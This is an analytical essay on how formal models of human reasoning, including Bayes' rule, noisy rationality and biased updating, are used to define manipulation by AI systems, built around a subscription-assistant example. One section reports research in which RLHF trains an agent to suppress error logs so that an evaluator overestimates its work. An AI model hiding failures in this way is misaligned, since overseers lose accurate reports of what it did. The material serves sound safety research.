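# How formal models of human behaviour separate reasoning from exploitable bias

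## What a definition of manipulation needs from a model of the person

Manipulation is a form of influence that people usually distinguish from both force and honest argument. Philosophers, and lately developers of AI systems, often explain the difference by saying that manipulation works through a person's irrationality and bypasses their reason. Applying that idea to an actual message requires a human model, which is a formal description of how a person turns information and preferences into choices. The model also needs a rule for which steps between message and choice count as reasoning and which count as bias or error. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built several such models, and they do not all use the same rule.

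A hypothetical company sells a subscription by the month or by the year. Its AI shopping assistant begins telling users, truthfully, "most customers like you choose the annual plan", and the share of users choosing that plan rises from 27% to 73%. Nothing else about the offer changes. Did the assistant give users a reason to choose the annual plan, or did it bypass their reasoning?

There is a decent case either way. Other customers have had the chance to compare prices and learn how much they use the service, so if people with your habits mostly settle on the annual plan, that is some evidence it would suit you too. But the sentence doesn't give a price or say how long people keep the subscription, and many people follow the crowd without asking what the crowd knows. A jump from 27% to 73% could come from weighing the evidence or from following the crowd. The fact that the sentence is true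 doesn't settle much either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real.

### The bypassing-reason criterion

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, traces the standard wording to the philosopher Lawrence Stern, who described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing" another person's rational or moral capacities to get some result. Cohen thinks this is probably the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart. The bypassing half gives the criterion that formal definitions try to capture: a message manipulates if it influences someone by a route other than their capacity to weigh reasons. (Subverting means engaging that capacity and spoiling its work. Formal models seldom separate the two, since a biased step is a biased step whether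 it replaces deliberation or corrupts it.)

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) finds problems with all the obvious readings of "bypass" in the claim that manipulation bypasses reason. On a literal reading, only something like subliminal advertising qualifies, and then only in its exaggerated popular form. This excludes guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulative. A looser reading, on which any non-rational influence bypasses reason, would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Widening "reason" to include some appeals to emotion requires saying which ones are rational, which was more or less the original question. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the case of testimony. People accept much of what others tell them without conscious deliberation because they trust the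 source, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation. The annual-plan message resembles testimony, which is part of what makes it hard to classify.

Definitions written for AI have inherited the problem. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, gave an early and unusually complete one. It concerns language agents, AI systems that act only by producing text. Such an agent communicates manipulatively if a human registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, provided the response has one of these causes:

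- the human's rational deliberation "has been bypassed";
- the human has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the human is under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not complying.

The annual-plan message meets the definition's other conditions if the company trained the assistant to sell annual plans. Users read the message, their response benefits the assistant, and nobody faces a penalty for paying monthly. Whether the message is manipulative then depends on whether it bypassed the user's deliberation or left the user with a faulty belief, and judging either requires knowing how a sound reasoner would have taken the sentence. Kenton and colleagues concede that it is not clear what counts as bypassing. They deliberately kept the definition broad because, for safety, they preferred to catch some harmless cases as well. Klenk objects that such a broad definition obscures what manipulation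 is and burdens designers with unnecessary requirements.

More recent definitions are not much more specific. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It permits sharing evidence and rules out persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". The annual-plan message is accurate evidence but may work because of a bias, so it seems to be both permitted and ruled out.

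*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's manipulation tests, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, where a person changes their mind only if the evidence withstands their "rational scrutiny". But a user might scrutinise the assistant's sentence at length and still follow the crowd, out of the same habit that first moved her. The key phrase in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is "exploiting vulnerabilities" in how people make judgments, but the reader has to decide when a feature of someone's judgment is a vulnerability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is contentious in practice, and that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful cases.

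### Making the criterion computable

Carroll and colleagues complain that current notions of AI manipulation tend to be too vague to implement or else hard to carry from one domain to another. A formal definition can get past the vagueness by filling in three things:

1. a human model of how the person actually responds to messages;
2. a reference process, which the modeller labels rational, for how the person would respond if she reasoned well;
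3. a rule that counts influence as manipulation when it works through the difference between the two.

In the annual-plan example, the actual response is a rise of 46 percentage points, from 27% to 73%. If users following the reference process would have shown the same rise, none of it came through bias, and the assistant merely informed people. If they would have stayed at 27%, all 46 points came through bias. An experiment can measure the actual rise, but the modeller has to choose the reference process. That choice is a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as rational or wanted that no observation of behaviour can supply.

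"Works through" is a causal claim, and comparing final choices will not always test it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that it can be manipulation to get someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. For example, a user might choose an annual plan that would save her money, but only because other people chose it. Good reasoning would have led her to the same choice, so a definition based only on her choice would leave out how she reached it.

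For beliefs, the usual reference process is Bayes' rule, a formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that the annual plan suits her. Suppose also that the assistant could truthfully send its message to 80% of the people the plan suits and 30% of the people it does not. Out of 100 users in her position, the plan suits 40, and 32 of those see the message. It does not suit the other 60, and 18 of those see the message. The plan therefore suits 32 of the 50 people who see the message, so her belief should rise from 40% to 64% and no further.

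Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use this rule as the reference for people who do not live up to it. Their running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants when an order may be fraudulent. A merchant who discounts the warning ends up with a weighted average of the belief she started with (the prior) and the belief Bayes' rule prescribes (the posterior):

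actual belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × posterior

With α at 1, the merchant follows Bayes' rule, and with α at 0, she ignores the message. If the subscription user has an α of 0.5, her belief reaches only 52%, 12 points below the reference. Pan and colleagues describe both an actual response and a reference process, and they call the departure from the reference bias, though they are not trying to define manipulation. Their model also shows why a definition of manipulation needs a rule about what the influence works through. The merchant's bias is to under-react, which in their simplest case protects her by making her harder to persuade than a perfect Bayesian.

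### What people want and what they do

Choices depend on wants as well as beliefs. The vocabulary for this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets out this vocabulary clearly.

A policy is the full description of what a person does in every situation: which plan the user takes with the message on the screen, without it, at a higher price, and so on. (Strictly, 27% and 73% are shares of a crowd. The simplest models treat them as the chance that one typical user picks the annual plan.) A reward function is a numerical description of what she wants, a score for each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy. Write p for the planner, R for the reward function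 and π for the policy, and the relation is

p(R) = π

All of her rationality sits in the planner, and so do all of her biases.

A decomposition of a policy is a planner and a reward function that together reproduce it. The subscription user's policy has at least two plausible decompositions. In one, she wants whatever costs her least over the year, and her planner uses other people's choices as evidence about cost. In the other, she wants to be free to cancel, and her planner copies what most people do whenever someone mentions it. Either decomposition can produce 27% without the message and 73% with it.

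Regret is the value an action loses compared with the best available one, measured by a given reward function. Suppose a user buys an $80 annual plan instead of paying $10 a month, and she will want the service for five months. If she cares only about money, her regret is $30, because paying monthly would have cost $50. If not having to think about renewals is also worth $40 to her, the annual plan's net cost is $40, which is less than $50, so the same choice has zero regret.

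Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system may be manipulating a person when it pushes her towards situations where her policy does very badly by her own reward function. This definition fits the three-part form. Her policy is the actual response, the best policy for her reward function is the reference, and regret measures the distance between them. But computing the regret requires first specifying her reward function.

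It is therefore important to know which quantities are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them. The effect of the assistant's message is identifiable, because one can show the message to a random half of users and compare them with the rest. The scale of a perfect chooser's rewards is not, because doubling every score in her reward function leaves her best choice unchanged, but nobody needs to know that scale. The split between planner and reward function matters more. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's policy alone cannot determine it, and in the annual-plan example, one split makes the assistant an informant while another makes it a manipulator.

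### Prediction, rationality and wrongdoing

It is easy to take a human model suited to one question and use it, without noticing, to answer another. Data can settle which model predicts behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, on various data sets, people look less like perfect choosers than like noisily rational ones, who tend towards better options but make random errors. Persuaders also have reason to care which model fits. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares people who follow Bayes' rule with people who systematically distort it, and finds that the best way to send information depends on which kind of person is listening.

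Predicting behaviour accurately does not settle whether it is rational. A company could forecast the jump to 73% exactly without knowing whether following the crowd was sensible. Philosophers dispute whether quick rules of thumb such as "do what similar people do" are a form of reasoning. The standard of rationality is also unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several notions of reason, including objective, subjective, procedural and ecological ones, and notes that accounts of manipulation as interference with reason are hard to assess until we know which notion is meant.

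Which biases it is wrong to exploit is a separate question. The encyclopedia distinguishes identifying manipulation from judging it, and Kenton and colleagues take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Under most models, this would count as a bias, since the two figures carry the same information. It is still an open question whether a surgeon does wrong by citing the survival rate for the patient's own good, and some philosophers hold that such a nudge can be both manipulative and justified.

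Manipulation can also work without exploiting a bias. In emotional blackmail, for example, a friend might threaten to sulk unless you give in. The threat gives you a real reason to give in, so even a flawless reasoner might well do so. Kenton and colleagues include a clause on pressure to cover such cases, which a definition based only on irrationality would miss.

A company selling subscriptions might also argue that it can't avoid influencing people, since it has to list one of the plans first. Defenders of nudges make a similar argument about surgeons, who must quote either the survival rate or the death rate, and about cafeteria managers, who must put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into somebody, but that doesn't justify bumping a rival for the job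 out of the door just as it closes.

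## The noisily rational chooser

When AI researchers infer what people want from what they do, they most often use a human model called Boltzmann-rational choice, also known as noisily rational choice or logit quantal response. A Boltzmann-rational person tends to pick the better option but makes random errors, and she errs less when more is at stake. Write U(a) for the value she puts on option a, given what she believes. The chance that she picks it is

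P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

where the sum runs over every option b open to her, including a. With only two options, A and B, this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

so only the difference in value matters. The parameter β sets how closely her choices follow her values. At β = 0 she picks at random, which with two options means half the time each. As β grows towards infinity, she turns into a perfect chooser who always takes the better option.

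The formula comes from the logit models of choice that psychologists and economists developed in the second half of the twentieth century. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) gives the standard derivation. Each time the person chooses, the model adds a random shock to the value of every option, and she picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from the Type I extreme value distribution, which is lopsided, her choices follow the formula exactly.

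The modeller decides what the shock represents. It could be a lapse of attention or a personal circumstance that the modeller can't see. Feng and colleagues show that, on the second reading, the same formula describes a large population of perfectly rational people with different tastes. This reading is plausible in the annual-plan example because the 27% and 73% are shares of a group of users, and perhaps the 27% had good reasons to pay by the year. Calling the scatter irrational is therefore a normative assumption.

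AI researchers usually assume that a noisily rational chooser's departures from the best option are mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as capturing an "inability to optimize" the true reward, and warns that it is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. If a user takes an annual plan once to find out whether she likes it, the model would treat her choice as a mistake.

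On this usual reading, anything that pushes choices consistently in one direction belongs in U, and so counts as something the person wants or believes. Only the random scatter around U counts as irrational.

### The annual-plan message without a bias

If β is 1 and the annual plan is worth one unit less than the monthly plan to a typical user, the formula predicts that 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, of users will choose the annual plan before the assistant says anything about other customers.

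The message could not have raised the share to 73% just by making users less rational. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the share to 38%, and lowering it to 0 raises it to 50%. That is the limit, because a person who chooses completely at random picks the monthly plan half the time. Raising β reduces the share (to 12% at β = 2). With β at 1, the share reaches 73% only if the difference in value moves from −1 to +1, and the modeller can make that change in two ways.

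One is a change of belief. In the previous section's Bayes' rule example, the message properly raised a user's belief that the annual plan suits her from 40% to 64%. Suppose the plan is worth 4 units more to her than paying monthly if it suits her, and about 4.33 units less if it doesn't. The plan's expected advantage is then 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 4.33, or −1, before the message and 0.64 × 4 − 0.36 × 4.33, or +1, after it. A correct update would account for the whole rise.

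The other is a change in value. Perhaps users like doing what similar people do, and learning what those people do makes the annual plan worth two units more to them.

In both cases, if we read the scatter as error, 27% of users wrongly take the annual plan before the message and 27% wrongly stay on the monthly plan after it, so the error rate doesn't change. A perfect chooser with the same beliefs and values would have responded more strongly, going from 0% to 100%. So under this model, none of the 46-point rise comes from irrationality, and the message can't be described as exploiting a bias. The same would hold if users had copied the crowd out of habit, without learning anything or wanting anything new. The modeller would still have to enter the habit as a belief or a value, because the formula has no other place for it.

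U need not represent what the person really wants, so a modeller can include a term for "pull of the crowd" and label it a bias. But the label would come from the modeller, and the term would enter the formula like any other part of U.

The model can represent confusion. If a cluttered screen had raised the share from 27% to 45%, a fall in β from 1 to 0.2 would explain the rise, and it would be reasonable to accuse the company of profiting from its customers' confusion. But a difference in value of −0.2 instead of −1, with β still at 1, would also fit the 45%, because a single share determines only the product of β and the difference.

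### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems, usually treats people as Boltzmann-rational too. People compare pairs of outputs, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and further training pushes the AI towards outputs that score well. In theory this works well if people see everything the AI did, because enough comparisons make it possible to calculate every difference in value from how often people choose each output. At β = 1, for example, an output chosen 27% of the time is worth 1 less than the alternative.

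Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of what the AI did. She forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, calculates the expected value under that belief, and then chooses noisily. The training program still treats her choices as if she had seen everything.

In one example, an AI agent has installed some graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, which records any errors, or add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, the evaluator slightly dislikes hidden failures, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

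| What happened | True value | What the log shows about CUDA | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 11 | Success | 11 |
| Installation failed, error recorded | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| Agent never tried | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

Recording errors is worth 3.5 on average (half of 11 minus half of 4), and hiding them is worth 3. But hiding them appears to the evaluator to be worth 4.5, because a hidden failure looks like −2 instead of −5. Training on her feedback therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. With β at 1, she prefers the silent log to an honest error message 88% of the time. If she knew what had happened, she would prefer it only 27% of the time.

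With these values, the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log conceals a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents, the behaviour switched at exactly the threshold they had calculated.

An AI's policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it makes the evaluator overestimate the AI's work by more on average and also looks better to her. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5, and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5.

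A second failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy leads the evaluator to underestimate the work less on average but has a lower true value. In the paper's example, an agent can install the NumPy package quietly or with a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If she tends to assume that no log means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce the long log.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy favoured by RLHF that is worse than the truly best policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. On average, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. This difference is larger for a policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse, so that policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one.

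This argument doesn't require the evaluator to reason badly. Her even split between "hid a failure" and "never tried" could be a good Bayesian judgement about an agent she doesn't know. She lacks information about the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues prove that if she knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. If she had instead reached the even split by wishful thinking, the result would be the same, because the definitions depend on how her estimate compares with the truth, not on how she reached it. To apply them to the annual-plan message, we would check whether users now overestimate the plan, perhaps because they never saw the price, rather than whether they had good reasons to follow the crowd.

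Lang and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is "false in practice", but call it an optimistic assumption because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. They also give an example in which no way of choosing between results would help the evaluator. An AI can take action A, B or C. The results of B and C look identical to the evaluator, and the result of A looks different. C is the best action, though it occasionally misfires and produces A's result. Whatever rule the evaluator uses, her choices give no information about the difference between B and C, so the program gives their results the same score. If that score is higher than A's, the AI picks B because B never misfires, and if it is lower, the AI picks A, so it never has a reason to prefer C.

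This supports the view that missing information can do damage however people choose. It doesn't show that real human failings always make matters worse. In the CUDA example, an evaluator with an unreasonable level of suspicion would get an agent that records its errors honestly. (She would pay for it elsewhere. If the installation rarely worked, the agent should stop after the drivers, but it would attempt CUDA anyway, because a silent log would look to her like a hidden failure.)

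### What a persuader gains from noise

Feng and colleagues study the same kind of person from the persuader's side. They use a standard economic model called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't and commits in advance to a rule for what to tell her. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then acts. Their only change to the model is that she acts noisily.

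A sender can profit from this noise even with nothing good to offer. In one of their examples, buying leaves the receiver either 1 or 2 units worse off, with equal probability, and the sender earns money only when the loss is 2. A perfect chooser never buys. With β at 1, a noisy receiver who knows the loss buys 27% of the time when it is 1 and 12% of the time when it is 2. If the sender says nothing, the receiver expects a loss of 1.5 and buys 18% of the time in both cases. Silence therefore raises the chance of a sale from 12% to 18% in the case where the sender earns money.

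Vagueness doesn't always help the seller, though. Suppose a seller only wants the sale, whatever the product's quality. Against a perfect chooser, the seller's best plan is to lump the good cases together with as many bad ones as possible while she is still willing to buy. What the seller says about the remaining bad cases makes no difference, because she will refuse anyway. A noisy chooser sometimes buys even in those cases, and Feng and colleagues prove that the seller does best by disclosing each of them truthfully. Suppose she would lose 1 unit or 3 units in the remaining cases, with equal probability. If the seller discloses which it is, she buys 27% or 5% of the time, an average of 16%. If the seller blurs the two together, she expects to lose 2 and buys only 12% of the time. The chance of a mistaken purchase falls steeply at first and then levels off as the loss grows, so by disclosing,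 the seller gains more sales in the milder cases than it loses in the worse ones.

They also find that the less rational the receiver is, the more such a seller should reveal. If irrationality simply made people easier to fool, one might expect the seller to reveal less.

The seller doesn't need to know β very precisely either. The disclosure plan that is best for a perfect chooser always earns at least half as much as a plan tailored to the receiver's actual β. In the cases the first plan groups together, the receiver is at worst indifferent and so buys at least half the time, and no plan could do better than make her buy every time. But if the seller's profit also depends on the hidden facts, as in the example with losses of 1 and 2, the best amount of vagueness is so sensitive to β that no single plan can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit.

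In this model, a company's messages affect noisy receivers only through beliefs that they form by Bayes' rule, so the messages never bypass the receivers' reasoning. The receivers would make mistakes whatever the company told them, though one could fairly say that a company selling to them exploits those mistakes.

### When people are not like this

Suppose users really did follow the crowd out of habit, and the annual plan is still worth one unit less to them than paying monthly. A program that assumes noisy rationality would infer from the 73% who choose the annual plan that it is worth one unit more. The program would then keep recommending the annual plan as the one users prefer.

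Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm it does to treat a systematically biased person as noisily rational. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion, and had a program infer their reward functions from their behaviour. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. When the program assumed the people were noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias helped, even without knowing its exact strength.

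With the right model, some biased people's preferences were easier to infer than those of rational people. In one driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether she likes high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this preference when she starts to pass on the right.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the program to infer a badly wrong reward function. This is a worst-case result, and the proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the program happened to observe.

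They prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, under a condition that rules out such people. The condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. Small modelling errors also did little harm in their experiments, which included a Lunar Lander game with human players.

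That is encouraging for someone refining a model that is already close, but it helps less with the annual-plan message. If users follow the crowd out of habit, the noisily rational model, given their true values, predicts 27% where the company observes 73%, which is not a small error. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the right reward function if the human model were correct, so their result doesn't address the problem that several decompositions can fit the same behaviour. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate also studied wrong human models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lang and colleagues cite that paper for the general point that a wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

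In a more recent experiment with a language model, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, took thousands of questions designed to trigger known biases and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before RLHF, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary RLHF with β fixed at 1, it did so 1.8% of the time. Other fixed values of β did no better because, as the arithmetic of the annual-plan example shows, no value of β can turn a 75% majority for an answer into evidence against it.

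The remedy was to have another language model judge how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and to lower β for those that probably did, so that they counted for less. The share of unbiased answers rose to 67.6%. Because this β depends on which answer the annotator picked, it no longer describes how noisy she is. It works more like a measure of how far to trust a particular choice, and it is now the judge that separates reasoning from bias. On the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised most reliably, the method improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary RLHF. On the four types where the judge was close to guessing, the improvement was at most one point.

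Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they overrule them only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Anyone applying their method to the annual-plan message would first have to decide whether choosing the plan because most similar customers do is one of those cases.

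## The person who updates beliefs with a bias

In the noisily rational model, a user can go wrong only when choosing. Economists also study a person who always picks the option that looks best to her but may have revised her beliefs badly beforehand. They call this biased Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs by a rule that departs systematically from Bayes' rule. The simplest such rule is the weighted average that Pan and colleagues use, (1 − α) × prior + α × posterior. She under-reacts when α is below 1, like the merchants in the first section, and over-reacts when it is above 1. Psychologists have described under-reaction, which they call conservatism, since the 1960s. In *Bias Detection via Signaling*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which people's beliefs moved roughly as the formula predicts.

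In this model, reasoning is updating by Bayes' rule, and bias is the gap between the resulting posterior and the person's actual belief. The model sets no standard for her prior or her preferences, so a user who starts out 99% sure that annual plans are a trap, or who cares enormously about never seeing a renewal notice, still counts as perfectly rational if she updates correctly.

### Grether's rule and the general distortion function

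The economist David Grether proposed a different rule in 1980, and it became the most common one in the literature. It is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after = (odds before)^c × (likelihood ratio)^d

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the message is if the plan suits the user than if it doesn't. When c and d are both 1, she updates by Bayes' rule. If d is below 1, she gives the evidence too little weight. If c is below 1, she gives too little weight to what she believed before, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

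The user from the first section starts at 40% and should end at 64%. Under Grether's rule, with d at 0.5 and c at 1, she ends at 52%, almost the same as under the weighted average with α at 0.5. The two rules differ more when the evidence is conclusive. Proof that the plan suits her takes her to 100% under Grether's rule, whatever d is, but only to 70% under the weighted average. With base-rate neglect (c at 0.5), even a message containing no information moves her from 40% to 45%, because the smaller exponent pulls the odds towards even.

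De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, gather these rules and many others into one form:

belief after the message = D(posterior)

The distortion function D may depend on the prior and on the belief a message ought to produce, but on nothing else about the message. So two messages that ought to leave her with the same belief will do so, even if that belief is wrong. This form covers some kinds of wishful thinking, as well as people who update correctly but then give small probabilities too much weight when they decide. It doesn't cover correlation neglect, where someone reads one review on three websites and counts it as three reviews. This matters for the annual-plan message because many of the "customers like you" may have been copying other customers.

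A departure from Bayes' rule can make a person easier or harder to manipulate. De Clippel and Zhang point out that the worst possible target is a person who never changes her mind, and the best is one who believes whatever she hears. They also prove that a persuader can't rank any two updating rules of this form across all situations, provided that each rule always turns different posteriors into different beliefs, so Bayesian receivers are neither always easier nor always harder to persuade than receivers biased in this way.

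### How a bias can protect

Pan and colleagues illustrate their model with a prior of 0.25, an action threshold of 0.60 and an α of 0.70. In the annual-plan example, the plan suits 25 users in every 100. Each user starts out 25% confident that it suits her and buys once her confidence reaches 60%. The company wants as many sales as possible. As in the Bayesian persuasion model of the previous section, it commits to a rule for when the assistant sends its message, and users know the rule.

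Suppose first that users follow Bayes' rule. The company sends the message to all 25 people the plan suits and to as many of the other 75 as it can. At least 60% of the recipients must be people the plan suits, so it can add about 17 others, for a total of about 42 sales.

With α at 0.70, a user's belief still has to rise by 35 points, but she moves only 70% of the way to the posterior, so the message has to justify a rise of 50 points, to 75%. The company can then add only about 8 people the plan doesn't suit, and it makes 33 sales.

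In this example, a buyer gains 2 units from a suitable plan and loses 3 from an unsuitable one, so she breaks even if she believes the plan is 60% likely to be suitable. The table shows how users fare at four values of α when the company uses the best rule against each.

| α | Belief the message must justify | Sales per 100 users | Sales to people the plan doesn't suit | Users' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
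| 0.4 | No message is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 33 | 8 | +25 |
| 1 | 60% | 42 | 17 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 50 | 25 | −25 |

Users who under-react to evidence, with α at 0.7, do better than perfect Bayesian reasoners, whose gains and losses cancel out exactly because the company pushes them to the point of indifference. But under-reaction stops helping below an α of about 0.47, because even proof wouldn't raise a user's belief to 60%, and she misses out on a plan that would have suited her.

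Pan and colleagues prove that in their model persuasion never leaves an under-reacting person worse off, on average, than hearing nothing. The evidence is always stronger than she thinks, so if a message makes her want to switch, she has even better reason to switch than she realises. She can be better or worse off with a persuader who knows her α than with one who takes her for a Bayesian. In one of their examples, with three options, a receiver with an α of 0.2 gets a third of a unit from the persuader who knows her α and nothing from the one who doesn't. With an α of one third, she gets 0.25 from the persuader who knows it and 0.30 from the one who doesn't.

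They consider only values of α up to 1, so the last row of the table extends their example. With α at 1.4, the formula would put a user's belief below zero after a discouraging message, so we set it to zero. The plan now needs to suit only 50% of the people who receive the encouraging message. The company can therefore send it to 25 people the plan doesn't suit as well as the 25 it does, and users lose 25 units in total.

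Here the company does exploit a bias. A Bayesian who received the same message would update only to 50% and not buy, so all 50 sales depend on the over-reaction. But the company could have made 42 sales to Bayesians by choosing its recipients more carefully, so one could also say the bias added only 8 sales. A definition of manipulation would have to specify whether the comparison keeps the message fixed or lets the company adapt it. When α is 0.7, this choice doesn't matter, because a Bayesian would have bought too.

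### Bias or sensible distrust

Suppose a user follows Bayes' rule but suspects that the assistant sometimes opens the wrong customer's file. She thinks that, with probability 1 − α, it picked a customer at random and sent whatever message that customer's file called for. In that case she learns nothing about herself from the message. Overall, wrong files also produce each message exactly as often as right ones, so she can't infer from the message whether the assistant opened her file. She therefore gives her prior a weight of 1 − α and the ordinary posterior a weight of α, which is the formula for the biased person.

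The algebra is short. Let H be the hypothesis that the plan suits her and m the message. She thinks the chance of seeing m if H is true is

α × P(m given H) + (1 − α) × P(m)

Averaged over whether H is true, the chance of seeing m is still P(m). Bayes' rule then gives

P(H) × [α × P(m given H) + (1 − α) × P(m)] / P(m) = α × posterior + (1 − α) × prior

For the user who starts at 40%, the assistant sends the message to 80% of the people the plan suits, 30% of the rest and 50% of everyone. If she thinks there is an even chance that the assistant used the wrong file, she averages each of the first two rates with the 50%, which gives 65% and 40%. Bayes' rule then takes her to 52%, the same belief as the biased user with an α of 0.5.

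This holds for every message and every α from 0 to 1, so her choice after a single message can't show whether she is biased or sensibly distrustful. Her distrust is justified only if the assistant really does open the wrong file as often as she thinks. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) analyses a receiver who has good reason for distrust, because the sender who commissions a study to persuade her can, with some probability, influence the report. That sender tampers on purpose, whereas the assistant mixes up files by mistake. The receiver can even benefit when tampering becomes more likely.

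The equivalence is a special case of a result that Bohren and Hauser (2024) prove in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*. A biased rule gives the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied to a wrong model of where messages come from, as long as the prior lies between the beliefs the rule can produce, which roughly means that the messages don't all push her beliefs in the same direction. The result covers many standard rules, including over-reaction.

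A user with a prior of 25% sees the annual-plan message, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds should go from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. If she needs 60% to buy and she buys, she looks like someone who over-reacts with an α of 1.4. But if she takes the ratio to be 4.5, Bayes' rule gives her 60%, and buying is sound. A different prior or threshold could also explain the purchase.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Belief needed to buy | Belief by Bayes' rule | If she buys |
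|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 60% | 50% | She over-reacts |
| 25% | 4.5 | 60% | 60% | She reasons well |
| 33% | 3 | 60% | 60% | She reasons well |
| 25% | 3 | 50% | 50% | She reasons well |

The model can also reproduce the whole rise from 27% to 73%. Suppose the message raises every user's confidence from 25% to 60%, but users differ in how confident they need to be. Suppose also that 27% of them need no more than 25%, another 30% need between 25% and 50%, and another 16% need between 50% and 60%. If the true likelihood ratio is 3, the message justifies only 50% confidence, so 30 of the 46 points came through reasoning and 16 through bias. If users are justified in using a ratio of 4.5, all 46 came through reasoning. The right ratio depends on how the assistant chooses its recipients and what it means by "like you", and the user probably knows neither.

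Asking people to predict their own beliefs can help distinguish bias from distrust. Bohren and Hauser show that an updating rule and a forecast of one's future beliefs together determine the model of the messages, if any model fits both. The user who starts at 40% and has an α of 0.5 will end at 52% if she sees the message and 28% if she doesn't. If she distrusts the assistant, she will predict those numbers. If she thinks of herself as a perfect Bayesian, she will predict 64% and 16%, and no model of the messages can account for both her forecast and her behaviour. So a forecast can expose a bias she is unaware of, but it can't distinguish distrust from a bias she knows she has, because she would predict 52% and 28% in either case.

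Departing from Bayes' rule may not always be a mistake. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) considers Grether's rule with c at 1 and d below 1. Some statisticians recommend this as a guard against having the wrong model of the evidence, though a behavioural economist would call it an error. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that people with a wrong model can do better by departing from Bayes' rule than by following it. A user who doesn't know how the assistant picks its recipients may well have a wrong model, which would make Bayes' rule a questionable standard for judging her.

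### Learning α from choices

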